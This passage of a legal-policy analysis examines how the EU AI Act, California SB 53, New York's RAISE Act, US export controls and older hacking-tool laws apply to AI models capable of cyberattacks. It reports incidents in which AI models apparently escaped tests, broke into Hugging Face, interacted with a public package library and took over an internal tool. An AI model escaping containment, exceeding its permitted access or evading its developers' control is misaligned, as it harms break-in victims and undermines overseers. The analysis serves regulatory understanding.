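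The weak point is that each company sets its own limits on acceptable risk. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking but released it with safeguards that it considered sufficient. The AI Office can disagree, but it would have to show that the company's assessment was inadequate, and it depends heavily on the company's own evidence.

### Reporting a serious incident

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Signatories to the Code have fixed deadlines for a first report, which run from the moment the provider learns that its model was involved:

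- two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model's weights
- ten days if someone dies
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Suppose a criminal locks a hospital's records on 1 March 2027, and on 10 March the police tell an AI provider that the criminal used its model. If the hospital has permanently lost some of its systems, the provider's first report is due by 12 March. If the hospital has restored everything from backups, the disruption was not irreversible, and the provider probably has until 15 March. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

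A provider can't report an attack if it never learns that its model was involved. The reporting deadlines also do little against a criminal who runs an open-weight model at home, because the developer receives no record of how people use the model.

### The Commission's powers and its first inquiries

Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate breaches, order corrective measures and impose fines only on 2 August 2026 (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can demand documents and access to a model, require safeguards, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

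Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the AI Office sent requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One of the three topics was security, including whether providers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. According to Stanciuc, it asked for more detail about the break-ins and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

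OpenAI may have a separate problem with an earlier incident. Soares reports that in May its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares also reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required. If the Commission holds to that view, it accepts that the Act covers at least some incidents during testing.

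Timing may limit any fine, because all of these incidents happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to punish breaches of duties that already existed. The companies can argue that a fine for conduct in May or July would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case over failures that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment left uncorrected or an incident report that was still missing.

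### Whether the research exemption covers an escape

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the model reaches the market or goes into service. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. If an unreleased model breaks out of a hacking test, the lab can therefore argue that the Act does not cover any part of the incident.

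Some lawyers agree. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent had gone into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports this interview and the reply of an unnamed Commission official, who said that the Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. According to the article, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

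The comparison is a good policy argument but a weak argument about what the text means. The exemption depends on whether the provider has placed the model on the market or put it into service, and the legislators did not add that it ends when a test harms someone. They did exclude "testing in real world conditions", but by that they meant deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, such as trying out recruitment software on real applicants. A hacking test that reaches the internet through a badly configured connection affects a real victim, but nobody planned it as a trial of that kind.

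The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Commission has the better argument, because providers must address systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its release and use, and the mention of development would mean little if the duties began only on release. A lab could answer that the duties begin at release and then require the provider to account for development risks in retrospect. That reading is possible, but it would make the duty to manage development risks useless for preventing accidents during development.

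Whether the exemption applies also depends on the model, because it protects testing only before a model reaches the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, and if it was on sale in the EU when it helped to break into Hugging Face, OpenAI can't easily rely on the exemption for that model. But an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident, according to OpenAI's technical report (cited in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

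The dispute over internal models centres on recital 97. *Are You a GPAI Model Provider*, a guide from the US law firm Weil, concludes that the Act generally does not cover models used only internally, unless they are essential to a product or service or affect individuals' rights. A break-in that exposes personal data arguably affects those rights. The recital adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which supports the Commission. But its next sentence repeats the exclusion for models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping, which supports the labs. In any case, a recital cannot override an article. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, identifies four ways the Act could cover internal models and treats the exemption for scientific research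 as a particularly complex objection.

The better reading is that the exemption covers testing an unreleased model, but does not excuse a provider that already sells systemic-risk models from assessing the danger its development work creates. On that reading, the Commission could ask how OpenAI and Anthropic contain their tests, but it would have a weaker basis for fining either over an escape by a model the company had never released. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the inquiry described a similar theory to Bloomberg, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

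Winning that argument might not prevent the next escape. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can respond to a restriction by shutting down one model and using another. He suggests checking whether companies keep their promises under the Code and spelling out what the Commission could require of them, perhaps including cutting tests off from the internet until the lab fixes the problem.

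### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. Most duties, including publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and agreed to align it closely with California's law.

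| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations, or designation | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million for most duties | $500 million |
| First incident report | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the Code) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

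SB 53 covers only extreme cyberattacks. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model behaving in one of several listed ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. If a criminal directed a model at every step of an attack that cost a hospital $8 million, the loss would be far below the financial threshold, and the attack might not count as one carried out without meaningful human oversight.

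Model escapes fit the law's subject better. A large developer's plan must address risks from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments. These rules explicitly cover unreleased models, which avoids the EU's difficulty over whether such models are on the market. But a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face caused neither. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California could argue that agents that took over an internal tool at OpenAI met these conditions.

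Even when a report is due, it goes to the state. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. At $500 million in revenue, the lowest level at which the full law applies, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. The federal government may challenge both laws, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws.

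### Federal review and export controls

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, so a developer can refuse access without breaking any rule.

Export controls had a much greater effect. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Euronews reports that US security agencies had said Mythos found exploitable flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours. The Record reports that the controls barred foreign nationals, including EU customers, from using the models. Anthropic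 restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and these limits also ended within weeks.

This appears to be the only time a government has used legal powers to take a model off the market because of its hacking ability. The Lawfare analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Unlike an ordinary licensing law, it has no published standard for when a developer will need permission or which safeguards would earn it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the voluntary framework.

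Export controls are also poorly suited to the problem. They keep a model from foreigners but not from criminals in the United States, who are as dangerous to an American hospital as criminals abroad. During the weeks of restriction, the controls kept European defenders from using the models to find flaws in their own systems.

### Older rules on hacking tools

Legislators tried to restrict hacking tools long before AI models could write exploits. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise making or supplying a computer program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into a system, if the maker or supplier intends it to be used for such an offence. In a recital, the legislators explained that they wanted to protect people who make tools for testing security.

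A general-purpose model fails this test for two reasons. First, its developer designed it to answer questions, write software and do office work, and breaking into hospitals is a tiny part of what customers do with it. Second, the developer doesn't want the break-in. Knowing that some unidentified customer will probably misuse a product is different from intending the misuse, and refusals and account bans are evidence that the developer wants to prevent it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied similar reasoning in 2009, when it held that the country's ban on hacking tools does not cover a program merely because criminals could use it.

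Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a wider offence, which covers supplying an article "believing that it is likely" that someone will use it to commit a hacking offence, even if the supplier does not want them to. Read literally, the Act could make a provider's own risk assessment look like an admission of guilt. Under their guidance, however, prosecutors should consider whether the article has widespread legitimate uses and is sold through legitimate channels. A leading commercial model meets both conditions, so that outcome is unlikely.

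These offences cover someone who takes an open-weight model, trains away its refusals, fine-tunes it on malicious code and advertises it on a criminal forum. That person has adapted a program primarily for crime and intends buyers to use it for crime. The developer of the original model would not be liable for the adaptation.

Export rules on intrusion software similarly cover only specialised products. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to control products "specially designed" or modified to generate, deliver or command software that defeats a computer's protections. The EU and the US have both adopted versions of this rule. The rule was aimed at companies that sell spyware to governments. A general model can generate such software, but its developer did not specially design it to do so. An agent built solely to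 break into networks is much closer to the definition, and its maker may need a licence to sell it abroad.

Two exceptions narrow the rule further. After security researchers complained that it could stop them from reporting flaws across borders, the members exempted technical information exchanged for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. The controls also exclude software that anyone may freely obtain and pass on. That would normally include a model whose weights are free to download without restrictions, even though the provider cannot recall such a model after releasing it.

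A test based on purpose works for tools with one main use, but legislators can't adapt it to AI models just by loosening it. Replacing "primarily" with "capable of" would extend the offence to every coding model and to the scanners that hospitals use to protect themselves. The AI Act avoids this problem by regulating how a provider manages a capability, whatever its purpose.

### What the AI laws leave out

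None of the AI laws requires anyone to tell the maker of flawed software about the flaw. If a model finds a zero-day in a router, the provider may cite the finding in its report to the AI Office as evidence of the model's abilities without telling the router's maker. After an attack, the provider reports to the AI Office or to a state agency. An incident report could easily identify the flaw that the model exploited, and the authorities could pass it to the national security response team, but the reporting duties were not written for that purpose.

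The AI laws also give victims no compensation. Fines under the EU AI Act go to the public budget, and the Act gives hacked companies no right to claim damages. Only California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53's duties on developers, so a hacked hospital can't sue under it. An official finding that a provider had neglected its safeguards could still help a victim who sues for negligence.

These laws leave models below their thresholds almost entirely unregulated. Computing power is only a rough guide to how well a model can hack, because developers can train a smaller model on the output of a larger one, concentrate its training on security work, or give it better tools. AISI has found that open-weight models have trailed the best hosted ones by months rather than years, which suggests that a skill confined to a few regulated models today will soon be available in smaller ones. The Commission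 can designate such a model as a systemic risk, but it has to notice the model first, and by then people may already have copied the weights. In California, a start-up with $20 million in revenue could release a specialised hacking model without publishing any plan for managing its risks.
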